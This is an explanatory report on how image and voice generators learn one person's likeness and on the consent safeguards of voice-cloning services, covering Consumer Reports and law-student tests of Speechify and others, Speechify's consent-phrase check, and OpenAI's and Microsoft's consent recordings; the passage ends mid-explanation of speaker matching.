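# Safeguards on services that learn one person's face or voice

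## How a model learns one person from a few samples, and where a safeguard can act

Personalization adapts a general image or voice generator to reproduce one person from a few photographs or a short recording. Zero-shot cloning achieves a similar result without adapting the generator, which copies the person from a reference sample at the moment of generation. Both have ordinary uses. People make portraits of themselves in places they have never visited, and *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists speech interfaces, accessibility tools and film dubbing among the applications of cloned voices. Both also work on samples of someone who never agreed. For voices, the obvious dangers are impersonation and fraud. For faces, *Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) points to fake news and harmful images that target individuals.

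Some services require evidence that the person agreed to be copied. Others keep lists of faces or voices that nobody may copy, and some websites refuse to host finished models of real people. Researchers have also developed protective perturbations, or cloaks, which are small changes to a photo or recording, meant to go unnoticed, that spoil any model trained on it. Which safeguards can work depends largely on how the generator acquires the likeness.

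### Learning to remove noise

The best-known personalization methods for images work on diffusion models. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this type of model could produce high-quality pictures, and their training procedure is short enough to give in full. The training program takes a picture, x₀, and picks at random one of 1,000 noise levels, t. It draws a field of random numbers, ε, the same size as the picture, and mixes the two:

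xₜ = a·x₀ + b·ε

The factors a and b depend on the level, and their squares always add up to one. At the lowest level the picture is almost untouched, and at the highest hardly anything but noise remains. A neural network, f, receives the mixture and the level, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The loss, meaning the number that training reduces, is the squared difference between that estimate and the noise that really went in:

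‖ε − f(xₜ, t)‖²

The program adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower this number, then starts again with another picture. This trains the network only to estimate the noise in a picture, but the estimate can also be used to remove noise. To generate a picture, the program therefore runs the noising process backwards. It starts with pure noise, removes part of the estimated noise, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats these steps a thousand times.

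Text-to-image models give the network one more input, a list of numbers c that a language component computes from the caption. Because each training picture comes with a caption, the network learns to use the text to guide noise removal. At generation, the user's prompt replaces the caption.

### DreamBooth: tying a rare word to a person

A model trained this way can draw a dog, or a man in a grey coat, but not a particular dog or a private individual, because even a long description fits many individuals. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) solved this by briefly continuing the training on three to five photos of the subject, all with the same caption, which was a rare word followed by a class noun, as in "a [rare word] person". Common words made poor identifiers because the model first had to detach them from their old meanings. Random strings of letters did little better because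 the software that splits text into units tended to break them into single letters, which already have strong associations.

The loss has two terms (a weighting factor for the noise level is left out here):

‖ε − f(xₜ, t, c)‖² + λ ‖ε′ − f(x′ₛ, s, c′)‖²

In the first term, x is a photo of the person and c is the caption with the rare word. Lowering this term teaches the network to remove noise so that this person's face appears whenever the caption contains the rare word.

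Training on the first term alone causes two problems. Requests for any person start to produce this person, and the pictures lose variety and repeat the poses in the few photos. The second term, which Ruiz and colleagues call the prior-preservation loss, counters both. Before the extra training begins, the original model generates about a thousand pictures from the plain caption "a person". These pictures are x′, the caption is c′, and s is a random noise level chosen separately for them. Lowering the second term keeps the model able to draw people in general while it learns the one in the photos, and λ sets the weight of this term.

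Ruiz and colleagues measured the effect on 15 subjects. They scored how closely random members of the class resembled the subject, where a high score means that the model gives the class in general the subject's appearance. The score was 0.664 without the second term and 0.493 with it. Variety rose slightly, and likeness to the subject fell slightly, from 0.712 to 0.684. If the second term has worked, a moderator who checks a finished model by typing "a person" will see assorted strangers, and only the rare word will bring up the individual.

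About four photos and a thousand training steps are enough to teach an image model one person's face. *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also gives these figures. In 2022 the training took about five minutes on one data-centre processor. A few photos are enough because the model has already learned a lot about the subject's class, such as people or dogs. When Ruiz and colleagues trained with the right class noun, the likeness score was 0.744, compared with 0.454 with a wrong noun and 0.303 with none. The number of photos made less difference for familiar subjects. The score for a dog rose from 0.798 with one photo to 0.876 with four, while the score for an unusual backpack rose from 0.494 to 0.604. A fifth photo did not improve either score.

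All thirty subjects in those tests were objects or pets. Le and colleagues applied the same loss, with "person" as the class noun, to two collections of face photos. They reported that DreamBooth had by then become the core technique in many applications.

### LoRA: a person in a small file

DreamBooth in its original form changes every layer, so each personalized model is a full-sized copy of the general one. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, shrinks the part that changes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, and it applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Training leaves the original matrix W alone and learns a correction, so that the layer uses

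W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Take a W with 768 rows and 768 columns, which holds 768 × 768 = 589,824 numbers. At rank 8, B has 768 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 768 columns. Each holds 6,144 numbers, which makes 12,288 together, or about 2% of the original. In effect A boils the layer's 768 inputs down to 8 numbers and B spreads those 8 back out over 768 outputs. The correction can therefore push the output in only eight independent directions. Hu and colleagues bet that adapting a model to a new task needs few such directions, and on their language benchmarks the small correction did about as well as full retraining, sometimes better. B starts out as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the unmodified model.

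The trained B and A matrices make up the adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only with its base model. Hu and colleagues calculated that an adapter for GPT-3, a 350-gigabyte language model, took 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would therefore need about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for full copies. A user can switch adapters in moments by subtracting one BA from the weights and adding another.

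Users of image models widely adopted the method. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, call it a common recipe for teaching one subject to a model whose weights are public. An adapter made for one base model generally does not work with another, so users have to train new adapters for each new generation of models. Adapters are also easy to share because the files are small. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing number of ready-made public adapters and cites two hosts, Hugging Face and Civitai. Civitai bans models of real people.

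### Two ways to copy a voice

Voice cloning can also be done with or without training. *Voice cloning*, a guide from ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, describes the company's product of each kind. Professional cloning fine-tunes the speech model on the speaker's recordings, which changes its weights. Instant cloning leaves the weights unchanged and gives the model the sample as an extra input each time it generates speech, much as an image model takes a prompt. This is called zero-shot cloning. Fine-tuned voices sound more like the speaker than instant clones do when the speech differs from the samples. For example, an instant clone made from calm narration may sound different when expressing strong emotion.

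Fine-tuning needs far more audio than instant cloning. ElevenLabs asks for 30 to 180 minutes of good recordings for a professional clone. For an instant clone, it recommends one to two minutes and accepts as little as ten seconds. Microsoft's professional voice takes 30 minutes to three hours of speech and about 20 to 40 hours of computing, while its personal voice takes one minute of speech and under five seconds of computing. Microsoft's *MAI Voice 2 Model Card* describes a newer model that works from clips of 5 to 60 seconds.

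The shortest sample is for a model that anyone can download. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes cloning a voice from three seconds of speech. The model can use the clip together with its transcript, or only an embedding, which is a list of numbers computed from a voice or face so that samples of the same person produce similar lists. Jin and colleagues tested 18 open voice-cloning models and found that likeness improved quickly as the reference clip grew to roughly 8 to 12 seconds, the length of some voicemail greetings, and then levelled off for most of the models.

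Images have their own zero-shot methods. *Adapter Shield* (2025) and *DLADiff* (2025) both note that these methods need only one photo of the person, while DreamBooth and LoRA train on several, which may be hard to get. A ready-made component, often a face-recognition network, turns the photo into an embedding, and extra connections feed that embedding into the image model while it removes noise. Commercial systems such as OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 accept reference photos along with the instruction.

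### Four points at which a safeguard can act

A person, or somebody else, puts a sample of that person's face or voice online. A user then submits it to a service, a step called enrolment. The model generates pictures or speech, and if there was a training step, the user may also share the finished model. A safeguard can act at each of these points, but the party that controls it is often not the one that bears its burden.

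| Point | Typical safeguard | Who controls it | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Cloak on the photo or recording | The person in it, or the site that publishes it | The person in it |
| Enrolment | Consent and identity checks | The service that makes the copy | Honest users, and the service |
| Generation | Refused prompts, checks on outputs | Whoever runs the model | Honest users, and the service |
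| Sharing | Ban on hosting models of real people | The hosting site | Moderators, and makers of models with consent |

Cloaking is the only option in the table that a potential victim can use without anyone's cooperation. They must cloak every picture before publishing it and keep the original private. Photos that are already online, or that friends and newspapers post, stay unprotected.

Enrolment offers the widest choice of checks:

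- Self-attestation is a user's unverified statement, usually a ticked box, that they have the right to copy the person.
- Consent verification looks for evidence that the person agreed, such as a recording of them saying so. In a stricter version, the consent challenge, the service issues a phrase for one use and the speaker must read it aloud, so an old recording will not do.
- An identity-matching gate compares embeddings and allows or refuses the copy according to whose face or voice the samples contain. The service can require a match, for instance between the consent recording and the samples, or it can forbid one, with the people on a blocklist.
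- A liveness check tests that a live person is present, and not a recording or a synthetic copy.

These checks slow honest users down and sometimes keep them out. Microsoft asks for a spoken statement from the speaker and restricts its two voice products to approved customers and purposes. ElevenLabs writes that its voice check shows the requester was present and taking part but cannot guarantee that the recording belongs to them. Its terms make the customer responsible for authorised use.

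When generating pictures, a service can refuse prompts that name a real person, or compare finished pictures with a blocklist before releasing them. It has to do this for every request. When users run the model on their own computers, they control whether these checks happen. A site that hosts ready-made models can act only after a model of the person exists. It can make such models harder to get by removing them, but it cannot recall files that people have already downloaded.

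### When there is no training step

Enrolment checks remain possible with zero-shot cloning, as long as a service does the cloning, because the service still receives the reference sample and can ask whose it is. Microsoft requires the same spoken statement for its one-minute product as for the one that takes hours of studio recordings. The question comes up more often, though. With fine-tuning, the samples arrive once and one check covers all later output. Ren and colleagues point out that image models that accept reference photos work out the identity afresh for each request. A check would have to run on every request too, and tell a user's own portrait from a stranger's within the seconds that a user will wait.

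Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, so their rankings of rival products deserve caution. The company sells a third arrangement, in which it builds a stored profile of a person once and then uses it with several image models. A stored profile would again give a service a single enrolment at which to check consent, and a single record to delete if the person withdraws consent.

Checks on prompts and outputs still apply unchanged. Hosting bans mostly have nothing to target, because no file specific to the person exists. A site could take down only the general cloning model, which serves everybody.

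Most cloaks are designed to make training fail, and Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *No Way To Steal My Face* that they are much less effective against zero-shot methods, which involve no training on the person's photos. They give two reasons. Training writes the face into the model's weights, while a zero-shot method leaves the weights alone and passes in an embedding from a ready-made encoder, so a cloak that disrupts training may not affect a zero-shot method. Zero-shot systems also vary widely in which encoder they use and how they feed in its output, so a defender has no single target. Xiong and colleagues propose a cloak that also shifts the photo's embedding away from the real face, and report that it protects against both kinds of copying, including on systems they had not used to compute it.

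The hardest case for safeguards is a zero-shot model with public weights. The Qwen team, for example, released Qwen3-TTS under a licence that lets anyone download and run it. No service handles the sample or the output, and the user doesn't need a model from a sharing site, so a safeguard can act only at the first of the four points.

### What "working" means

A safeguard can fail by letting abusers through or by turning honest users away. For an identity-matching gate, the false acceptance rate is the share of mismatched samples it lets through, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine samples it refuses. Each rate means little without the other. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an off-the-shelf detector of synthetic speech, not a gate, tested on clones from Qwen3-TTS. On air-traffic radio, the detector flagged 87% or 92% of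 the clones, depending on the cloning mode, but it also flagged 99% of the genuine recordings because the noisy radio channel set it off. On recordings of meetings, it flagged 1% of the clones from one mode and 17% of the real speech. The study used the detector as distributed, without retraining, so a better-tuned one might do better.

Even a gate with low error rates can refuse more honest people than abusers, because most users are honest. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people enrol a voice in a month and 100 of them are trying to copy someone else. A gate with a false acceptance rate of 5% stops 95 of the 100. If its false rejection rate is 2%, it also refuses 198 of the other 9,900, so about two in three of the people it refuses have done nothing wrong. The gate may also let through more abusers than its measured false acceptance rate implies, because testers usually measure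 that rate with ordinary samples from different people, while a determined abuser will look for samples that pass.

Cloaks have to be evaluated differently because they don't block requests. Le and colleagues count a cloak as successful if the resulting model's pictures are badly distorted, show no recognisable human, or show the wrong person. Honest people who use a cloak must go to the trouble of applying it and accept visible or audible damage to their own files.

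Displacement is abuse that moves to another service or to software run at home. If a gate stops 95 abusers and 80 of them get their copy elsewhere, it has prevented 15 copies. A company can count the people it refused but cannot see where they went, so displacement is much harder to measure than either error rate. The quality of the alternatives gives an indirect indication. Baroudi and colleagues played listeners a real meeting recording and a clone of it and asked which was real. Listeners picked the Qwen3-TTS clone in 27% of rounds with one cloning mode and 36% with the other, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. For three other open systems, the figure was 9% or less. With only three listeners, the exact percentages are imprecise, but the gap between Qwen3-TTS and the other systems is wide, and Qwen3-TTS is free to download.

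## Speechify: from a ticked box to a spoken consent phrase

In March 2025, four of six popular voice-cloning services, including Speechify, would copy a stranger's voice for any user who ticked a box or made a similar promise that they had the right to do so. Cliff Weitzman, who has dyslexia, started Speechify to turn text into speech for people who have trouble reading, and it now also sells voice cloning to people who make voiceovers and to software developers. Since September 2026, it has required developers to send a recording of the speaker reading a phrase that Speechify issues for that one clone, instead of accepting the developer's promise.

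### The Consumer Reports test

The March 2025 finding comes from *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, an assessment by Consumer Reports, an American non-profit organisation that tests products. Justin Brookman described the method to a US Senate subcommittee two months later (*Statement of Justin Brookman*, 2025). Consumer Reports staff chose six services that were free or cheap and differed in their safeguards. They tried to clone one employee's voice on each service, using publicly available audio. NBC Miami reported the services' prices.

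| Service | Check before cloning | Price of a clone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Self-attestation | $5 | Clone obtained |
| Speechify | Self-attestation | Free | Clone obtained |
| PlayHT | Self-attestation | Free | Clone obtained |
| Lovo | Self-attestation | Free | Clone obtained |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | $1 | Clone obtained with a replayed recording, but a poor likeness |
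| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Free | Harder to pass, but open to a statement forged with another cloning service |

Self-attestation turns away almost no honest users, but it doesn't stop anyone willing to lie. It may make a careless user reconsider, and it gives the company grounds to close an account later. Even that depends on knowing who the user is. Brookman told the senators that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for only a name, an email address or both to open an account, so a user could make a false promise under an invented identity.

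ElevenLabs pointed Consumer Reports to other safeguards, which Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* lists as customer screening, a spoken test called a voice CAPTCHA, and software that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. Blocking famous voices would not have protected the employee in the test, or most victims of telephone fraud.

Accounts of Resemble AI's check differ. Brookman said that both Resemble AI and Descript required the customer to speak a specific phrase. NBC Miami and IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) describe a ban on uploads for the first clone, which meant the user had to record the audio on the spot. The testers got past Resemble AI's check by playing a recording of their colleague. According to IT Brew, the resulting clone was not a "compelling" impersonation. Speech loses detail when a microphone picks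 it up from a loudspeaker, so the rule may have made the copy worse even though it did not prevent it. A test with one voice cannot separate that effect from the quality of Resemble AI's model. A company spokesperson told NBC that Resemble AI had "robust safeguards" against impersonation.

Descript did best of the six services tested. Its users had to record a specific consent statement, which NBC Miami reported was difficult to fake except with a clone made elsewhere. Descript's protection therefore depended partly on its competitors, and four of the other five services would supply a clone to anyone who ticked a box.

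### Recommendations, and how far six services go

Consumer Reports recommended that companies confirm the speaker's consent, for example by asking for a recording of a unique script. It also recommended keeping customers' payment cards on file, so that companies could trace fraudulent audio to an account. To help other people recognise generated speech, it recommended a watermark, a signal hidden in the audio, and a public tool to detect it. It wanted services to block clones of influential people and refuse texts containing phrases common in scams. It also suggested that companies consider supervising the making of clones instead of letting customers do it alone.

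The requests in Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) relied largely on existing law. Consumer Reports asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to finish a rule against impersonating individuals and to keep enough staff to investigate cloning companies. It asked state attorneys general to use the enforcement powers they already had.

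Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study had a small sample and relied partly on companies' own reports, and that some companies did not respond. One successful clone is enough to show that a ticked box does not stop a dishonest user, because the box works the same way for every voice. Testing one voice gives much weaker evidence about Descript and Resemble AI, whose checks might do better or worse with other speakers, microphones or testers. The study also did not measure how often these two checks refuse people who are cloning their own voices. Its six hand-picked services cannot represent the whole market, which includes models that people run at home with no check.

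### What the law students tested

Sixteen months later, Speechify's voiceover product still relied on a ticked box. On 27 July 2026, Consumer Federation of America (2026) announced that it had asked the FTC and the state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. Students at UCLA Law School's Information Policy Lab had tested the product and prepared the complaint, published as Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026).

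The students opened accounts on Speechify's reading app and on Speechify Studio, a separate voiceover product whose plans with cloning started at $19 a month. An account required only an email address and a password. In Studio they found two apparent safeguards, a script for the speaker to read aloud and a tick box with a name field where users declared that they had the right to upload the voice.

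Neither safeguard stopped the students. Studio accepted a recording whose words did not match the script, and a user could skip the reading step by uploading an audio file. The name field accepted any name, so one person could clone many voices, each under a different name. Users also had to confirm that they were not submitting the voice of a celebrity or politician, but the students cloned former president Joe Biden's voice from a speech.

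The mismatched recording is good evidence that Studio did not compare the spoken words with the script. It is less clear whether Speechify meant the script as a consent check. Its separate documentation for developers offers a passage to read while recording a sample, with tips on pace and background noise, because clear speech makes a better clone. The script in Studio may also have been meant to produce a clear recording. The students argue that the script's purpose matters less than how it looked to customers, who would reasonably take it for verification because it came just before the consent box.

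They then tested whether Speechify would refuse suspicious text by entering messages modelled on known scams, including a fake delivery fee, a boss who urgently needs gift cards, a tax official who threatens criminal charges, and a grandchild who needs bail money. Speechify's stock voices and the clones read all of them without a warning. The Biden clone also read the message from the fake robocalls that told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the 2024 primary. According to Brookman, the people behind those calls had used ElevenLabs. A voice cloned in Studio also worked in the free version of the reading app, so a user without a Studio subscription could generate speech with it.

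The students don't report how many attempts they made, and they did not run a listening test or try the same scripts on other services. Their results show that Speechify let these particular scripts through, but not how convincing the audio was or whether Speechify was more permissive than its competitors.

### The legal argument

The complaint relies mainly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC considers a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Consumer Federation of America argues that voice cloning without real consent checks meets all three conditions. It says that fraud causes serious losses, and that the person whose voice is copied is often not a Speechify customer and cannot prevent the copy. It also says that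 better checks, such as live confirmation from the speaker, are affordable, so Speechify could keep the benefits of cloning without accepting this risk.

The point about avoidance is the strongest, because someone who has never heard of Speechify cannot opt out of it. The comparison of drawbacks and benefits is less complete, because the federation treats stricter checks as a minor inconvenience and doesn't estimate how many honest customers they would turn away.

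A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer who interprets it reasonably, and if the misunderstanding affects the customer's decisions. The federation argues that the box and the script gave a false impression of protection. This theory fits the facts less well, because the people allegedly misled are Speechify's customers, while the main victims of cloning are outsiders. A fraudster who gets past the script is not deceived by it either. The federation answers that honest customers would trust the service less if they knew that it accepted any recording. It also points to Speechify's advertising, which offered to "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and promoted a Barack Obama voice simulator for which the students found no evidence of a licence. Speechify's own terms prohibited deceptive clones made without the speaker's explicit consent.

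Speechify might respond with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This US law generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. A website is usually not liable for a defamatory comment that a user posts on it, for example. The federation gives two main reasons why Speechify should not get this protection:

- Speechify helps to create the audio. Section 230 covers information from another provider, and the law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as its provider. A user supplies a few seconds of speech and some text, and Speechify's model generates a recording that did not exist before. The federation compares this with a 2008 case against Roommates.com, in which an appeals court denied protection to a site whose own forms made users state discriminatory housing preferences.
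- The claims concern Speechify's own product design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same appeals court allowed a claim over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. The federation argues that cloning without a consent check is a similar design choice.

Speechify could reply that its tool is neutral because the user chooses the voice and the words. The Roommates.com decision distinguished neutral tools from features that contribute to the illegality, and a checkbox backed by an unenforced rule could count as either. The complaint asks for an investigation, so a court would have to decide the question only if a regulator or a state sued.

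The federation also cites state laws against digital forgery. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects everyone's voice, not only performers'. Washington's law has an exemption for online services, as Section 230 defines them, so the federation would have to win much the same argument there.

The complaint opens with the $3.5 billion that Americans reported losing to impostor scams in 2025. That FTC figure includes scams that involved no AI, so it does not measure the harm done by voice cloning. NBC Miami reported in 2025 that there was little research on how often audio scams use AI. Relatives who took such calls told Consumer Reports that the voice sounded exactly like a grandchild's or nephew's. But fraudsters were impersonating grandchildren before cloning existed, and a frightened listener is not a reliable judge of how a voice was produced.

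The students argue that Speechify had known about the weakness of self-attestation since the Consumer Reports assessment, which named the company. They add that Speechify never answered Consumer Reports' questions. The federation's announcement of the complaint contains no response from Speechify or from any regulator.

### How the consent challenge works

Speechify's developer interface lets other companies build voice cloning into their own software. It used to require a typed name and email address for the speaker. This was self-attestation in another form, because the developer could type anything. On 23 September 2026 Speechify switched that option off for every customer and made a consent challenge compulsory. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the new process:

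1. When the speaker is ready to record, the developer gives Speechify the speaker's full name. Speechify returns a phrase and an identifying code.
2. The speaker reads the phrase aloud, exactly as written, and the developer records it. Speechify's *Voice Cloning Quickstart* sets the length at 5 to 30 seconds.
3. The developer sends Speechify this recording, the code and a separate voice sample of 10 to 30 seconds from which to make the clone.
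4. Speechify transcribes the recording and compares the text with the phrase it issued. It also compares the speaker's voice with the voice in the sample.
5. If both match, Speechify creates the clone and keeps the recording as evidence of consent. If either does not match, it refuses.

The transcript check stops a user from submitting just any recording of the right person, and the speaker check stops them from reading the phrase themselves and submitting somebody else's voice for cloning. According to Speechify's *API* changelog entry of 16 August 2026, the speaker check did not work at first. Until then, the process confirmed only that someone had read the phrase, so an account holder could read it on another person's behalf and the system would still create the clone. In the entry, Speechify describes the fix as closing a gap "the flow was always meant to close".

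The phrase works only once and soon expires. If every customer read the same sentence, as with Microsoft's fixed consent statement, one recording of a person saying it could support any number of clones, including ones the person knew nothing about. A new phrase each time avoids this, because the person has probably never said those words in that order. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposed a similar "voice consent gate", with a fresh sentence recorded straight from the microphone. The short time limit also gives a forger less time to prepare a fake reading. Speechify also cancels the phrase after any refused attempt, so a user cannot keep adjusting a recording until it passes.

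However, a new phrase does not limit the number of attempts. If the two checks wrongly accepted 1% of forged recordings (an invented figure) and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 50 times with different phrases would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting failed attempts per account would reduce that risk.

The main remaining weakness is that a clone made with another service can read any phrase, including one issued a minute earlier. Testers identified the same weakness in Descript's check. Speechify's migration guide lists refusals for a misread phrase, a different speaker and an unusable recording, but none specifically for synthetic speech. The consent challenge reliably stops only old recordings and impostors who read the phrase in their own voice.

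A phrase such as "I agree to let this company copy my voice" also makes clear to the speaker what they are agreeing to. Someone who reads an unrelated sentence for a stranger may not know what they are agreeing to, yet both recordings could pass the same checks.

### Who finds it harder to make a clone

Honest users now need the speaker at a microphone, even if they already have hours of good recordings. In Speechify's developer web console, users who upload a sample must also record the phrase. A speaker who misreads a word has to start again with a new phrase. Speechify's migration guide doesn't give a failure rate for genuine speakers. Runway, which sells AI video tools, uses a similar check. Its help page, *Voice verification*, gives some idea of the causes of failure, telling users to check for background noise, a poor microphone, or a tone of voice that differs between the sample and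 the consent recording.

The consent step may be a harder problem for people who have lost their voices, because they cannot read a new phrase aloud. Gradient Flow lists them among those who benefit from cloning, since old recordings can give them a synthetic version of their own voice. Speechify's *Voice Cloning API* states that no clone can be created without the consent step. Applied strictly, this rule would stop these people from cloning their own voices, which they have every right to do.

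Speechify made nearly the same statement about the old system, which required a typed name and email address as the record of consent. *Voice cloning ethics* described consent as a requirement that the interface enforced, with no way to skip it. Both statements were accurate, but under the old system the developer could meet the requirement without contacting the speaker.

### What the new check leaves out

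The new rule applies only to new clones. Existing clones still work, and Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* confirms that those made under the old system carry only the typed name and email address. If someone cloned a stranger's voice in August 2026, the change did not remove the clone. Speechify could have asked for a consent recording for each old clone and disabled those without one, but that would have broken the products of developers who had permission but could no longer reach the speaker.

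The change may not cover the products that the students tested. Speechify tells developers that its consumer reading app is separate from the developer interface, and the new documentation does not mention Speechify Studio. The complaint's findings on Studio may still apply.

Speechify's other recent measures match the rest of Consumer Reports' list more closely. The company limits cloning through the developer interface to paid plans, which gives it a payment record for each customer. According to its changelog, developers can now attach an anonymous code for each of their users, so that Speechify can block one abuser without cutting off a whole company. The changelog also lists a public tool that checks recordings for Speechify's watermark and a block on creating clones in certain jurisdictions. Speechify determines location from the computer that sends the request, which for many apps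 is the developer's server, not the user's device.

Speechify announced the new consent check on 13 August 2026, 17 days after the complaint, and made it compulsory within two months, but this timing does not show that the complaint caused it. The students tested the consumer products, and the change is in the developer interface. Consumer Reports had recommended a unique script more than a year earlier, and the changelog entry of 16 August suggests that the speaker check was already part of the design. Speechify's stated reason is that cloning a voice without checking consent is a safety liability, and it used this to justify a much shorter notice period than its usual 12 months. The date for ending the old system still changed. Speechify had told some customers it would be 1 September, and Releasebot's *Speechify Updates & Release Notes* (2026) preserves a later notice that set 7 October,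 two weeks after the actual switch-off. Legal pressure probably influenced some of the other measures, since Speechify attributes the public watermark tool to a California law.

### The other five services since 2025

Speechify's developer interface now has a stricter consent check than any of the six services had in the Consumer Reports test. Comparing it with the other five services' current checks is harder because the available information is uneven.

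ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, notes that the ElevenLabs safety policy does not specify how the company confirms consent. Under the policy, cloning without permission can lead to account suspension, and possibly a report to the police, but only if someone discovers the abuse.

Descript's requirement for a recorded statement was the strongest in 2025. ConductAtlas (2026) also tracks Descript's terms, which the company updated in May 2026. They include a section on user consent for voice cloning. The terms can bind customers, but they do not show whether Descript still requires the recorded statement or can now detect synthetic ones.

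On 29 June 2026, Resemble AI's *Upgraded voice flow and deprecation of legacy voices* (2026) announced a simpler way to create voices and explained how existing customers could move to its newer models. The replayed recording that worked in the 2025 test may or may not work on the new system. For PlayHT and Lovo, the most recent evidence is that March 2025 test, in which both services accepted a user's word.

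## OpenAI and Microsoft: a consent recording matched to the voice sample

Like Speechify, OpenAI and Microsoft compare the spoken words with a set text, and the speaker with the voice that the customer wants to copy. Their consent sentence is fixed, however, so anyone can know it in advance. Protection therefore depends mostly on the voice comparison and on rules about who may clone a voice at all.

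### Voice Engine, the 2024 preview

In late 2022 OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that imitated a speaker from a 15-second sample. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the company did not fine-tune the model for each speaker, so this was zero-shot cloning. OpenAI first used it with hired voice actors, for ChatGPT's spoken replies and for six preset voices that developers could build into their products. In late 2023 it let a small group of partners copy other voices, and it described the results in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024). Doctors at one partner, a neuroscience institute at the hospital group Lifespan, used the sound from a school project video to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech because of a brain tumour.

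At that stage consent depended on contracts. Partners agreed to get the speaker's explicit and informed consent and to tell listeners that the speech was AI-generated. They also agreed not to build tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model, but did not release the model widely. It argued that any broad release should include a check that the original speaker was "knowingly adding their voice to the service", along with a list of prominent voices that nobody could copy.

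### OpenAI's two recordings

OpenAI now offers cloning to selected customers, with a check of the kind it proposed in 2024:

1. The speaker records a consent sentence, which OpenAI provides in 16 languages. In the English version the speaker claims ownership of the voice and agrees that OpenAI may make a synthetic model from it. Any departure from the wording makes the request fail.
2. The customer uploads a separate sample of the same person, no longer than 60 seconds. For GPT-Live, OpenAI's model for spoken conversation, the sample must contain at least five seconds of actual speech.
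3. OpenAI rejects the request if the speakers in the two recordings do not match. Otherwise it creates the voice.

Customers must ask OpenAI's sales team for access, and each organisation can create at most 20 voices from recordings. One consent recording can support several voices if the same speaker makes several attempts. The customer types in a name, but OpenAI's *Create voice consent* describes this only as a label for the recording. OpenAI therefore learns that the consent recording matches the voice sample, but not who the speaker is.

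Like Speechify's phrase, the consent sentence could shut out people such as the patient in the 2024 preview, and OpenAI's instructions mention no alternative for them.

### Voices from a description

Customers can also create a voice for GPT-Live by describing it in words, for example as a calm adult with a smooth tone and a slight accent. This method requires no voice sample or consent recording, and it is open to every customer of OpenAI's developer interface, with a limit of 100 voices per organisation. OpenAI forbids children's voices and requests to imitate a named person, a public figure or a fictional character.

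The difference in treatment makes sense because a description contains much less information about an individual than a recording does. "A woman in her thirties with a low, slightly hoarse voice" fits a great many people. The result may still sound like a real person, and OpenAI warns that these voices may not be unique. Without a reference sample, OpenAI can't check for an identity match unless it compares each finished voice with a list of known people. It keeps the customer's original description with the saved voice, so a reviewer could later see whether the customer had tried to describe a particular person.

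### Microsoft's statement and its access rules

Microsoft's consent statement is more detailed. The speaker gives their first and last name and the name of the company that will use the voice, and acknowledges that the company will create and use a synthetic version of it. The customer also types in the speaker's and company's names, which must match the recording, according to Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project*. Microsoft also uses the statement to verify that the speaker is the person in the training recordings.

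Naming the company limits what someone can do with a stolen or reused recording. If a voice actor records OpenAI's sentence for one customer, another customer who obtains the file could submit it with a sample of the same actor, because the sentence mentions only OpenAI. A Microsoft statement made for one company should fail when a different company submits it. But Microsoft's wording is weaker in that the speaker says only that they are "aware" of the copying, while OpenAI's sentence includes the word "consent".

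Microsoft also seems to restrict access more than OpenAI does, judging by OpenAI's short notice about eligible customers. Microsoft's customers must register and describe their intended use. Under the rules in force in July 2025, only companies that worked with a Microsoft account team qualified, and Microsoft was not accepting requests to join that group. The registration rule also applied to existing customers, who lost access after 30 June 2023 if they had no approved application. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* limits personal voice, the product that needs only a one-minute sample, to uses that Microsoft has approved in advance.

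When Microsoft first sold cloned voices on these terms, it also banned simulating politicians or government officials "even with their consent", according to iStart's *Digital speech gets neural overhaul*. The rule protected listeners, who could be misled by a fake speech even if the politician had approved it.

### How a service decides whether two recordings match

Neither company's instructions explain how it compares voices or give a threshold or error rate. Most speaker-matching systems follow the same general three-step method.

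First, a neural network trained on speech from thousands of people turns each recording into an embedding, usually a list of a few hundred numbers.

Second, the system calculates how similar the two lists are. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v, the program multiplies each number in u by the corresponding number in v, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both lists:

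similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

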